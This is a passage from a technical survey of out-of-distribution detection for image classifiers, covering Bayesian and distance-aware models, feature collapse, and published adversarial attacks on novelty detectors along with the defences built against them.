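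The method needs examples of unfamiliar data, and Meinke and Hein used a collection of 80 million small images. The method also does somewhat worse on familiar data. The error rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.3% to 25.9%, and about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images received a confidence below 0.11. The density models added little on ordinary novel images. A simpler method called outlier exposure trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on the same unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.953 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, compared with 0.942 for Meinke and Hein's model and 0.873 for a plain classifier.

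### Uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. Far from the training data, small differences in the weights produce large differences in the logits, which makes the averaged prediction less confident.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this for two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the weights. The gap between the two logits then has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, and the averaged confidence is approximately

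$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

In the last region that a ray enters, $m$ grows in proportion to the scale $\alpha$ and $v$ in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and the fraction approaches a constant. If $m = 0.5\alpha$, the gap on the toy network's ray, and $v = 0.25\alpha^2$, the fraction tends to $0.5/\sqrt{0.25\pi/8} \approx 1.60$ and confidence levels off near 0.83.

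| Scale α | Single weights | Gaussian weights, v = 0.25α² | With a cubic term, v = 0.25α² + 0.01α³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.786 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.562 |

Confidence on these remote inputs no longer reaches 1, but it stays above chance (0.5). A detector with a threshold of 0.9 would flag them, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would accept them.

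A wider distribution over the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues tested a version that treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, on a pair of MNIST digits that are hard to tell apart. On noise images scaled up 100 times, average confidence fell from 100% to 67.5%, and the AUROC rose from 0.002 to 0.996. On the real digits, average confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The method works on an already trained network and requires little extra computation. It increased the time to classify the CIFAR-10 test images from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds.

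The theorem covers only two classes, and with more classes the results were less consistent than Kristiadi and colleagues suggest. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the version with uncertain weights only in the last layer lowered average confidence to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for MNIST. A version with uncertain weights in all layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but took 21.5 seconds to make predictions that the plain network made in 0.4 seconds.

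Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removes the plateau by making the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The extra variance comes from an infinite number of ReLUs. Imagine them spaced evenly along a line, where the ReLU at position $c$ outputs $x - c$ once $x$ has passed $c$. If each has an independent random weight, their variances at $x$ add up to

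$$\int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}$$

Far enough from the data, no more ReLUs switch on in a finite network, so its variance grows only with the square of the distance. Adding this random function to the logits leaves their means unchanged, and confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$ as the distance grows.

The last column of the table shows how slow the decline can be. With the invented coefficient of 0.01, confidence first rises and doesn't return to its starting value until a scale of about 255. The proof also relies on approximations to the averaged prediction. In the experiments, though, confidence fell to chance level at fairly small scales.

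The method has little effect nearer the data unless it also uses random functions of the hidden layers' features. With these added, Kristiadi and colleagues measured the share of novel images wrongly accepted as familiar, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Averaged over five sets of novel images, this share fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10. They had tuned the method on noise images, which made calibration on familiar images slightly worse.

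### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues keep the winning logit from pulling away from all the others by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs, with a logit that grows faster than the rest. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the last layer's features $G_i(x)$, while the new one is a weighted sum of their squares:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

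For a ReLU network, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost every ray. On the toy network's ray, both features equal $\alpha$. Suppose both weights are 0.01 and $b = -5$, so the extra logit is $0.02\alpha^2 - 5$. It overtakes the cat logit at a scale of about 55. The probability of "cat" is still nearly 1 at scale 40, but only 0.001 at scale 60. The location of the crossover depends on training, and the theorem doesn't determine it. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images as training examples of the extra class.

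They compared several methods, again with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. The remote inputs were noise images scaled up 10,000 times, and the novel images came from six other collections. The table gives the false acceptance rates.

| Method | Remote noise, CIFAR-10 | Novel images, CIFAR-10 | Novel images, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
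| Extra class without squares | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squares | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| Gaussian mixture on the features | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |

The squares mattered on remote noise, where the extra class without them averaged 20% over five runs (the average and spread are consistent with one run failing completely). They made almost no difference on realistic novel images, where most of the improvement seems to come from training an extra class on the random images. The Gaussian mixture, a density model of the plain classifier's features, rejected all the remote noise but did much worse than the extra class on realistic images. So a method's success far from the data is weak evidence that it will detect realistic novel images.

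### Posterior networks

None of the guarantees so far depends on examples of novel data, but Meinke and Hein's model and the extra class both use such examples in training. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that no collection of examples can represent everything a model hasn't seen, and they train their model only on familiar data.

An encoder network maps each input $x$ to a short list of features $z$, and a density model estimates how densely each class $k$ fills the space of features. If the training set contains $N_k$ examples of the class, the model treats

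$$\beta_k = N_k\, q(z \mid k)$$

as the number of examples of class $k$ that it has seen near this input. It adds one imaginary example of every class and divides by the total. With three classes and 97 nearby cats, the probability of "cat" is 98/100, or 0.98. With 0.3 of a cat it is 1.3/3.3, or 0.39, and with no evidence at all it is 1/3.

Each density must integrate to 1, so assigning a lot of evidence to one part of the feature space leaves less for the rest. This limit applies to the feature space, but any number of inputs can share the same features. Charpentier and colleagues describe how the model behaves where the density is low, but they assume that novel inputs land there.

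A theorem from *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) fills part of this gap. When an input $x$ is scaled by a large enough $\alpha$, a ReLU encoder outputs $z = \alpha V x + a$. If the rows of $V$ are linearly independent, $z$ goes to infinity for almost every $x$ as $\alpha$ grows. A density with bounded slope must approach zero there, so the evidence does too. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) relies on this theorem for a model that predicts how single cells respond to interventions.

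The condition on $V$ matters more here than the similar condition in the overconfidence theorem, because violating it could keep confidence high, whereas a violation in that theorem could keep confidence low. For example, if the toy network's two ReLUs were the encoder, the features would be zero at any distance wherever both ReLUs are off, and the evidence would stay at whatever the density model assigns to zero.

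### Gaussian-process output layers

A Gaussian process predicts from similarity to training inputs, much as an RBF network does, but it also gives a variance. The variance is small near the training inputs and rises to a fixed prior level far from them, where the mean prediction returns to zero. Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, replaced a network's last layer with a Gaussian process. They call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty reflects how far an input lies from the training data, and they prove that distance awareness is necessary for the best possible worst-case uncertainty estimates. A later version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), explains that the output layer measures distance between hidden features, not between inputs.

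An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, and the choice of approximation affects the model's uncertainty far from the data. Liu and colleagues used a finite number of random features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues trained this model on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. Its uncertainty in the gap was wide, as it should be, with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as where there were data. A model with finitely many features has finitely many weights, and enough data will determine them all, even if none of the data come from the gap. Van Amersfoort and colleagues instead used an approximation that summarises the training set by a few representative points and keeps infinitely many features. On CIFAR-10, ten such points were enough, and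 the model ran only 3% slower than one with a softmax.

### Feature collapse

Posterior networks and Gaussian-process layers both measure distance between features, which for images is far more meaningful than distance between pixels. This only works if the network gives novel inputs different features from familiar ones. When it gives both the same features, a failure called feature collapse, no density model or Gaussian process placed on top can distinguish the two.

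van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate it with two clusters of points in a plane. To separate the clusters, a network needs only one direction, and theirs squashed the whole plane onto a line. A point far from both clusters landed among the training data. For networks with a Gaussian-process layer, training even rewards the collapse. Once the model fits the data, the rest of the training objective is a penalty that shrinks as the features of the training inputs become more alike. The problem can easily go unnoticed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that networks with and without collapse can have the same test accuracy.

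The usual remedy is to require that the network roughly preserve distances. For some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, any two inputs should satisfy

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \leq \|G(x) - G(x')\| \leq L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which each add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights so that $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the correction can't cancel the difference between two inputs, and the block multiplies distances by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. These factors multiply from block to block, so the guarantee is loose for deep networks. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, distances may shrink about a thousandfold or grow 58-fold.

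Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a Gaussian-process model on CIFAR-10 with and without the constraint and tested it on house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498 without it, but only the constrained network had residual connections. Kristiadi and colleagues had earlier reported 0.986 on the same task for a similar model that used a residual network without spectral normalisation, so the architecture may account for much of the improvement.

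The constraint can make van Amersfoort and colleagues' network preserve distances between typical images, but no training method can make it preserve distances between all images. The network reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 640 features. No continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 can give every input its own output, so some different images must have exactly the same features.

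Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied the remedy to new kinds of model. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) applies it to networks that learn to predict a whole function from a few of its points, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies it to models with many related outputs. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds a Bayesian output module to vision transformers, the architecture behind many current image models. It enforces only the upper limit, and only within the module. For the lower limit, it assumes that the transformer's pretraining has prevented collapse. Detecting novelty depends on the lower limit, because a network that gives all inputs the same features satisfies any upper limit.

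Other recent work tries to calculate or measure distance awareness. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a known limit $L$ on how fast both the true function and the learned one can change. Moving a distance $d$ from a training point then increases the error by at most $2Ld$. This bound holds at every distance instead of only in the limit, but nobody knows $L$ for a task like recognising animals. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) notes that checking everywhere whether uncertainty rises with distance is intractable, so it measures the share of randomly sampled directions in which uncertainty rises as one moves away from the nearest reference point. A high share is reassuring about inputs that arise by chance, but an attacker can choose one of the remaining directions.

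### Remote inputs and slightly altered ones

A guarantee about inputs far from the training data does not cover inputs that an attacker has altered slightly. Suppose a photograph of a cat is close to the training data, and an attacker changes each pixel by at most 4/255 so that the classifier labels it a dog. The altered photograph is still very close to the training data, so a model whose confidence depends on distance between inputs need not become less confident. If the model instead measures distance between features, the change may produce a large distance, but an adaptive attack can keep that distance small.

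An attacker can also start with a novel image and look for a small change that gives it familiar features. The upper limit on stretching restricts this only slightly. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 produces a total change of length 0.87. If the limit allows a network to stretch distances 58-fold, that change could move the features by as much as 50, which may be more than enough to cross from novel to familiar. Ruling this out for a particular input requires a certificate. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) introduced such attacks on the uncertainty estimates of the family of models that includes posterior networks.

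Meinke and Hein's experiments show that a detector can reject sufficiently remote features by construction and still fail under attack. Meinke and Hein started from images of uniform noise and used PGD to make each detector as confident as possible, within a region where their own model's confidence provably stays near chance. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance between features, which has this rejection property, had perfectly separated plain noise from real images on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 1.00. After the attack its AUROC was 0.00, so it rated the attacked noise as more familiar than real photographs. The regions were large, and some of the resulting images differed considerably from the original noise, but none of the regions contained a training or test image.

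## Small input changes that reverse a detector's verdict

An attacker can change a novel input so that its familiarity score rises to the threshold, or change a familiar one so that its score falls below it. Call the change $\delta$, and let $\|\delta\|_\infty$ be the largest change to any single pixel value. To get a novel input $x$ accepted, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} s(x + \delta)$$

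and succeeds if the score reaches $t$. To turn a familiar input $x$ into a false alarm, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} s(x + \delta)$$

and succeeds if the score drops below $t$. PGD works for both problems. The attacker doesn't need the true maximum or minimum, only some point on the other side of the threshold.

### One gradient step on a linear score

Suppose an image has four pixel values between 0 and 1, its score is

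$$s(x) = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.5x_4$$

and the threshold is 0.5. The novel image (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) scores 0.40, so the detector flags it. The gradient is simply the list of weights. With a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, the attacker brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the other two, each by the full budget. The score rises by 0.031 to 0.431, and the detector still flags the image.

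The same limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel allows a much larger change in the score when the image is larger. For any linear score with weights $w_i$, the most effective change moves the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, while changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The squared weights in the example add up to 1. If there are $n$ weights of equal size with the same sum of squares, each has size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a random change still moves the score by about $\epsilon$, but the most effective change moves it by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$.

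| Pixel values | Size of each weight | Typical effect of random signs | Effect of chosen signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.87 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 0.0026 | 0.016 | 6.1 |

With 3,072 values, a novel image's score can rise from 0.40 to 1.27 and a familiar image's score can fall from 1.20 to 0.33, which reverses both verdicts. This assumes that every pixel is far enough from 0 and 1 to move by the full amount allowed. Real scores aren't linear, so PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step.

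### Four kinds of input

Papers use the word "adversarial" for several different inputs, and a result about one kind often doesn't carry over to another.

| Input | Starting point | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Novel input | unfamiliar | no change |
| Adversarial example | familiar | the classifier picks a wrong class |
| Attacked novel input | unfamiliar | the detector accepts it, often as a chosen class |
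| Familiar input made to look novel | familiar | the detector raises an alarm |

Whether a novelty detector should flag an adversarial example depends on what the detector is for. A photograph of a dog whose pixels have changed by 4/255 is still a photograph of a dog, so a detector that accepts it may be working as its designers intended. But the classifier still gets it wrong, and someone using the detector as a safety check would want the image flagged.

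Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, measured a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on familiar and novel images with and without an attack. Without the attack, its average confidence was 0.99 on familiar images and 0.53 on novel ones. After an attack that steered every image towards "cat", the average was 1.00 for both, so the low confidence that usually distinguishes novel images had disappeared.

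### Detectors built to catch adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, all designed to separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. They considered perfect-knowledge (white-box) attackers and two weaker kinds. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method but must train a copy on different data, and a zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector.

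None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner measured difficulty by the average Euclidean length of the change an attack needed, and set no fixed limit on that length.

The detector most like those in the previous section estimates how densely training examples of the predicted class surround an input's features, and flags inputs where the density is low. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attackers who were unaware of it, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original photographs. It caught such attacks on MNIST digits, so Carlini and Wagner changed the attack's objective to penalize densities below the training set's median. The new attack evaded the detector, but the average change to the image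 grew from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing.

Another design gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about the defense. An attacker who knew exactly how the defense worked succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed against an undefended classifier.

The most resistant detector used Monte Carlo dropout and flagged inputs on which the predictions varied. It caught 95% of zero-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10 and still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. That result alone would have made the detector look fairly robust. They traced the problem to their objective, whose values varied over several orders of magnitude, making it hard to optimise by gradient descent. They then optimised an average over many fixed copies of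 the network, each with different units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes on CIFAR-10 were about five times larger than without a detector but still imperceptible.

### Attacks aimed only at the classifier

Many later tests use the weakest of these attackers. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that engineers can add to a trained classifier. They attacked only the classifier, then checked whether each detector's scores separated the attacked images from ordinary ones. They judged the detectors inadequate, with partial exceptions for two based on Mahalanobis distance.

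The table shows some of their AUROCs for a classifier of ImageNet photographs. PGD and FGSM had a perturbation limit of 4/255, and FGSM makes its whole change in a single step. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose another class.

| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
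| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |

Under PGD, the energy score rated nearly every attacked image as more familiar than nearly every real photograph, probably because PGD keeps optimizing after the predicted class has changed and drives the wrong class's logit to extreme values. An upper threshold on the score would have flagged almost all of these images, and could also catch many inputs far from the training data. It would be little use against DeepFool, which stops just past the class boundary. An attacker who knows about the threshold can also stop before reaching it.

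The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 0.9995 should also be read cautiously as evidence of robustness, because the same detector did no better than chance under DeepFool. When Meinke and Hein aimed PGD at a Mahalanobis detector itself, its AUROC fell to 0.00. They used different images and networks, but the comparison suggests that the 0.9995 was so high because the attack was not designed to keep the features familiar.

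More recent detectors haven't done much better. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, ran ten attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, again without aiming at the detectors. Averaged over the attacks, the AUROCs of 15 existing detectors ranged from 0.47 to 0.71. Their own detector, TriScore, combines energy, closeness to a class boundary, and the stability of the prediction when the image is flipped or cropped. It had the highest average on all four classifiers, but the averages were only 0.62 to 0.72. To catch 95% of the attacked images, an operator would have to accept false alarms on 71% to 89% of the ordinary ones.

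### Making novel inputs pass

Sehwag and colleagues started with images that belonged to none of a classifier's classes and used PGD to alter them so that the classifier would assign them to a chosen class. If the detector relies on confidence, the attack's objective needs no separate term for the detector, because high confidence in the chosen class also makes the detector accept the image.

Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors that were among the best of their time. ODIN uses temperature scaling and slightly changes each input to raise the classifier's confidence before scoring it. On CIFAR-10, up to 81.6% of attacked novel images got past ODIN and were assigned the class the attacker chose. The figure was 47.1% for the other detector, which relied on a classifier trained to be unsure about synthetic novel images. Across all of the researchers' tests, detectors that caught close to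 85% of unmodified novel images missed up to 99.8% of attacked ones.

The starting point also mattered for classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. Attacks on one such classifier succeeded 22.9% of the time when they started from familiar images and 87.9% of the time when they started from Gaussian noise. The classifier had been trained on small changes to familiar images, and noise images are far outside that range.

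Larger models improved the detection of ordinary novel images but did not remove this weakness. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Powerful Near Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attacked detectors built on large pretrained models, including on the difficult task of telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Small changes to an image could switch the verdict from familiar to novel, or the reverse. Detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, were also vulnerable. Combining several detectors helped somewhat.

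An attacker who starts from a novel input may have no reason to keep the change small, since nobody will compare the result with an original. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, dropped the perturbation budget altogether. They took an image generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture, and trained it on human or cartoon faces. For a classifier $F$ and a chosen class $c$, they then searched for

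$$\min_z \, \ell\big(F(G(z)), c\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier assigns the generated picture to $c$. The search changes the generator's input, so the pixels change together. With access to the classifier and no detector in place, 97% to 100% of attempts succeeded on average, even though the classifiers had learned only objects or traffic signs.

Hu and Pang repeated the attack against three detectors, each with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. ATOM is trained partly on attacked novel images. The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 classifier. An attempt counts as a success only if the detector accepts the image and the classifier assigns it the class the attacker chose.

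| Detector | Novel images accepted without attack | Faces, model access | Cartoons, model access | Faces, queries only | Cartoons, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 55% | 96% | 87% | 45% | 59% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.11% | 44% | 13% | 35% | 63% |
| ATOM | 0.014% | 86% | 56% | 23% | 34% |

Without an attack, the detector ATOM accepted about one novel image in 7,000. When an attacker with access to the model searched for small input changes, ATOM accepted 86 of 100 face images, and 99 with a different optimisation method.

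Each percentage comes from only 100 attempts, and one attack's success rate is only a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve. Some of the percentages are clearly too low. Attacks using cartoon faces fooled the outlier exposure detector 13% of the time with model access and 63% of the time with queries alone. An attacker with model access can also run the query attack, so the 13% must reflect a poor search.

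### Making familiar inputs raise alarms

An attack can cause a false alarm without changing the classifier's answer. The photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox has a confidence of 0.936. If an attacker lowers the cat logit to 2 and raises the fox logit to 0.5, confidence drops to 0.63. The classifier still correctly answers "cat", but a detector that flags confidence below 0.75 now flags the photograph. Someone who monitored only the classifier's accuracy would not detect the attack.

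Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, developed an attack that makes small changes to images to lower a classifier's confidence when it is right and raise it when it is wrong. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same, but the classifier ends up more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. The attack worked on ImageNet classifiers that used softmax confidence, ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. It targeted the ability to recognise errors on familiar images, so it isn't direct evidence about novelty detection, but an attacker could produce false alarms by lowering confidence in the same way.

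In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked novelty detection in Dirichlet-based models, which include posterior networks. These models output a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, which is narrow when the model has a lot of evidence and wide when it has little. The researchers changed familiar inputs to reduce the apparent evidence and, in a separate attack, changed novel inputs to increase it. After either attack, the uncertainty estimates no longer reliably separated familiar from novel inputs.

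*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a similar set-up to compare the two directions on current detectors. The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier after 40 steps of PGD, averaged over six sets of novel images.

| Budget | Confidence, familiar images lowered | Confidence, novel images raised | Energy, familiar images lowered | Energy, novel images raised |
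|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 4/255 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Here it was easier to make novel images look familiar than to make familiar ones look novel, possibly because familiar images start with large gaps between their logits, which the attack must first undo. But this difference doesn't hold in general. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the energy score's AUROC was 0.02 when the attack lowered the scores of familiar images and 0.05 when it raised those of novel ones.

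An attack can lower the scores of familiar images or raise those of novel ones, and resistance to one attack doesn't imply resistance to the other. A detector called PRO searches around each input for the lowest score it can find and uses that score. Adding PRO to a detector based on distance to class boundaries raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 from 0.59 to 0.72 when the attack lowered familiar images' scores, but only from 0.44 to 0.48 when it raised novel images' scores. On CIFAR-100, adding PRO made detection slightly worse under the second attack. Stoica and colleagues argue that a detector that itself pushes scores in one direction is vulnerable to attacks that push them the opposite way.

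### Attackers without model access or exact control of pixels

The most damaging results so far come from attacks in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can set every pixel. Critics object that few real attackers can do either. But anyone who uploads a file to an online service controls all of its pixels, and there are at least two ways to attack a model without knowing its parameters.

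An attacker without direct access to the target can train a substitute and hope that images that fool the substitute also fool the target. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained a classifier with the extra adversarial class on each half. Attacks computed on the first classifier fooled the second 98% of the time. The average change was 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 required with direct access, which made the attack more visible. Against the density detector, an attacker who knew the classifier and had 5% of the training data succeeded with changes no larger than those of an attacker with full knowledge.

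Attacks can also transfer between detectors attached to the same classifier. Gursoy and Mansard found that TriScore fails against attacks designed for it, and that the same images often evade detectors they were not optimised against, namely those based on confidence, energy and three related scores. An attacker may therefore not need to know which of these detectors is in use.

If a service returns class probabilities, an attacker can instead estimate the gradient by querying the service, changing a pixel slightly each time and observing how the output changes. With two queries per pixel value, a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 300,000 queries for each step, so attackers usually change pixels in groups. Sehwag and colleagues used this method to make Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service classify plainly harmless images as objectionable with high confidence. For a safety gate,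 this is a false alarm.

Some attacks need only the predicted class. Hu and Pang tested one, HopSkipJump, on classifiers without a detector, with a budget of 8/255 and up to 25,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, 86% to 98% of attempts reached the chosen class, compared with 25% to 27% on a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Their own query attack, which uses the full output and has no budget, also had low average success rates, between 0.2% and 3%, on traffic-sign classifiers protected by ATOM. Limited access can therefore make attacks much less successful. But these averages are for reaching a specified class, and an attacker who only wants an input to be accepted can pick the easiest class. For one traffic-sign classifier, the average was 1.4% but the rate for the most vulnerable class was 30%.

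Cameras take away exact control of the pixels, because the lighting, angle and distance all change the image. An attacker can allow for this by optimising the average score over random transformations $T$ that imitate such conditions:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[s(T(x + \delta))\big]$$

A change that works only at one exact angle scores poorly on this average, so the search favours changes that still work when photographed. Sehwag and colleagues used the same principle to alter custom signs and logos so that a classifier mistook them for real traffic signs. They set no perturbation budget in this experiment. A passer-by has no original to compare a strange logo with, so the attacker can alter it as heavily as needed to fool the classifier.

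## Detectors trained or certified to withstand attack

A defender can respond to these attacks by training on attacked inputs, by proving that no input change within a set size limit can reverse the detector's decision, or by computing the score from many noisy copies of the input. All three methods help to some degree, but the amount is harder to determine because several published figures come from attacks that were not designed to fool the detector.

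### Training on attacked noise

Hein and colleagues first tried to reduce overconfidence by adding noise images to the training set and penalising confidence on them. They made half of the images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing every pixel at random, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast. After this training, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave new noise of the same kind a confidence of 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes. But altering the noise with PGD still raised average confidence to 0.985.

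Their second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), therefore penalises confidence on the worst image near each noise image. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over training images $x$ with correct class $y$. In the second, $Z$ is a random noise image, and the maximum is reached at the image $u$ within $\epsilon$ of $Z$ on which the classifier is most confident. Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so each training step approximates it with 40 steps of PGD. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\epsilon$ to 0.3, almost a third of the pixel range.

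The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Plain training | With noise images | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attacked noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

The test on attacked noise was fair in that the attack targeted confidence, which is the detector's own score, and ran for 200 steps instead of 40. But the test used the same kind of noise and the same attack budget as the training. ACET did no better than plain training on CIFAR-100 photographs, and it performed at chance on adversarial examples. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested ACET on novel photographs, including attacked ones. They report that, with the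 threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ACET wrongly accepted an average of over 60% of novel images on CIFAR-10 and over 80% on CIFAR-100.

### Training on attacked photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to photographs. Their method, ALOE, alters familiar images to make the classifier mislabel them, and alters outlier photographs to push the class probabilities as far from uniform as possible. The classifier then learns to resist both attacks. ATOM, which largely the same group published in 2021, selects the outliers most informative for the current detector instead of drawing them at random.

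Mirzaei and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, argue that outliers close to the familiar data are especially valuable when the detector has to withstand attacks. In an appendix, they explain this using inputs with a single feature. To illustrate with invented numbers, if familiar inputs lie between 0 and 4.5, novel ones lie between 5.5 and 10, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5, then only a threshold of exactly 5 withstands every attack.

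If all the training outliers lie above 8, an attack can move them down only to 7.5. Any threshold from 5 to 7.5 then separates the attacked training data perfectly, so training does not favor 5. A detector with its threshold at 7.5 accepts 44% of evenly spread novel inputs without an attack and 56% with one. If the training outliers began at 5.5, only a threshold of 5 would separate the attacked data perfectly.

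### Tests with larger budgets

The first tests of these defences were fairly mild. Mirzaei and Mathis note that ALOE's designers used a budget of 1/255 and that ATOM's designers attacked only the novel images. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Moakhar and colleagues attacked both familiar and novel images, used PGD against the complete detector, and raised the budget to as much as 8/255. Almost all of the defences did worse than chance under these attacks.

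In the defence ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), one network generates artificial outliers and a second learns to tell familiar inputs from outliers, using features from a classifier that already resists attacks. ATD's training includes attacks on real images, both familiar ones and outliers, but not on the generated outliers, because attacking those made training unstable. A later defence, RODEO, uses CLIP and a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise) to make varied outliers that still resemble the familiar images.

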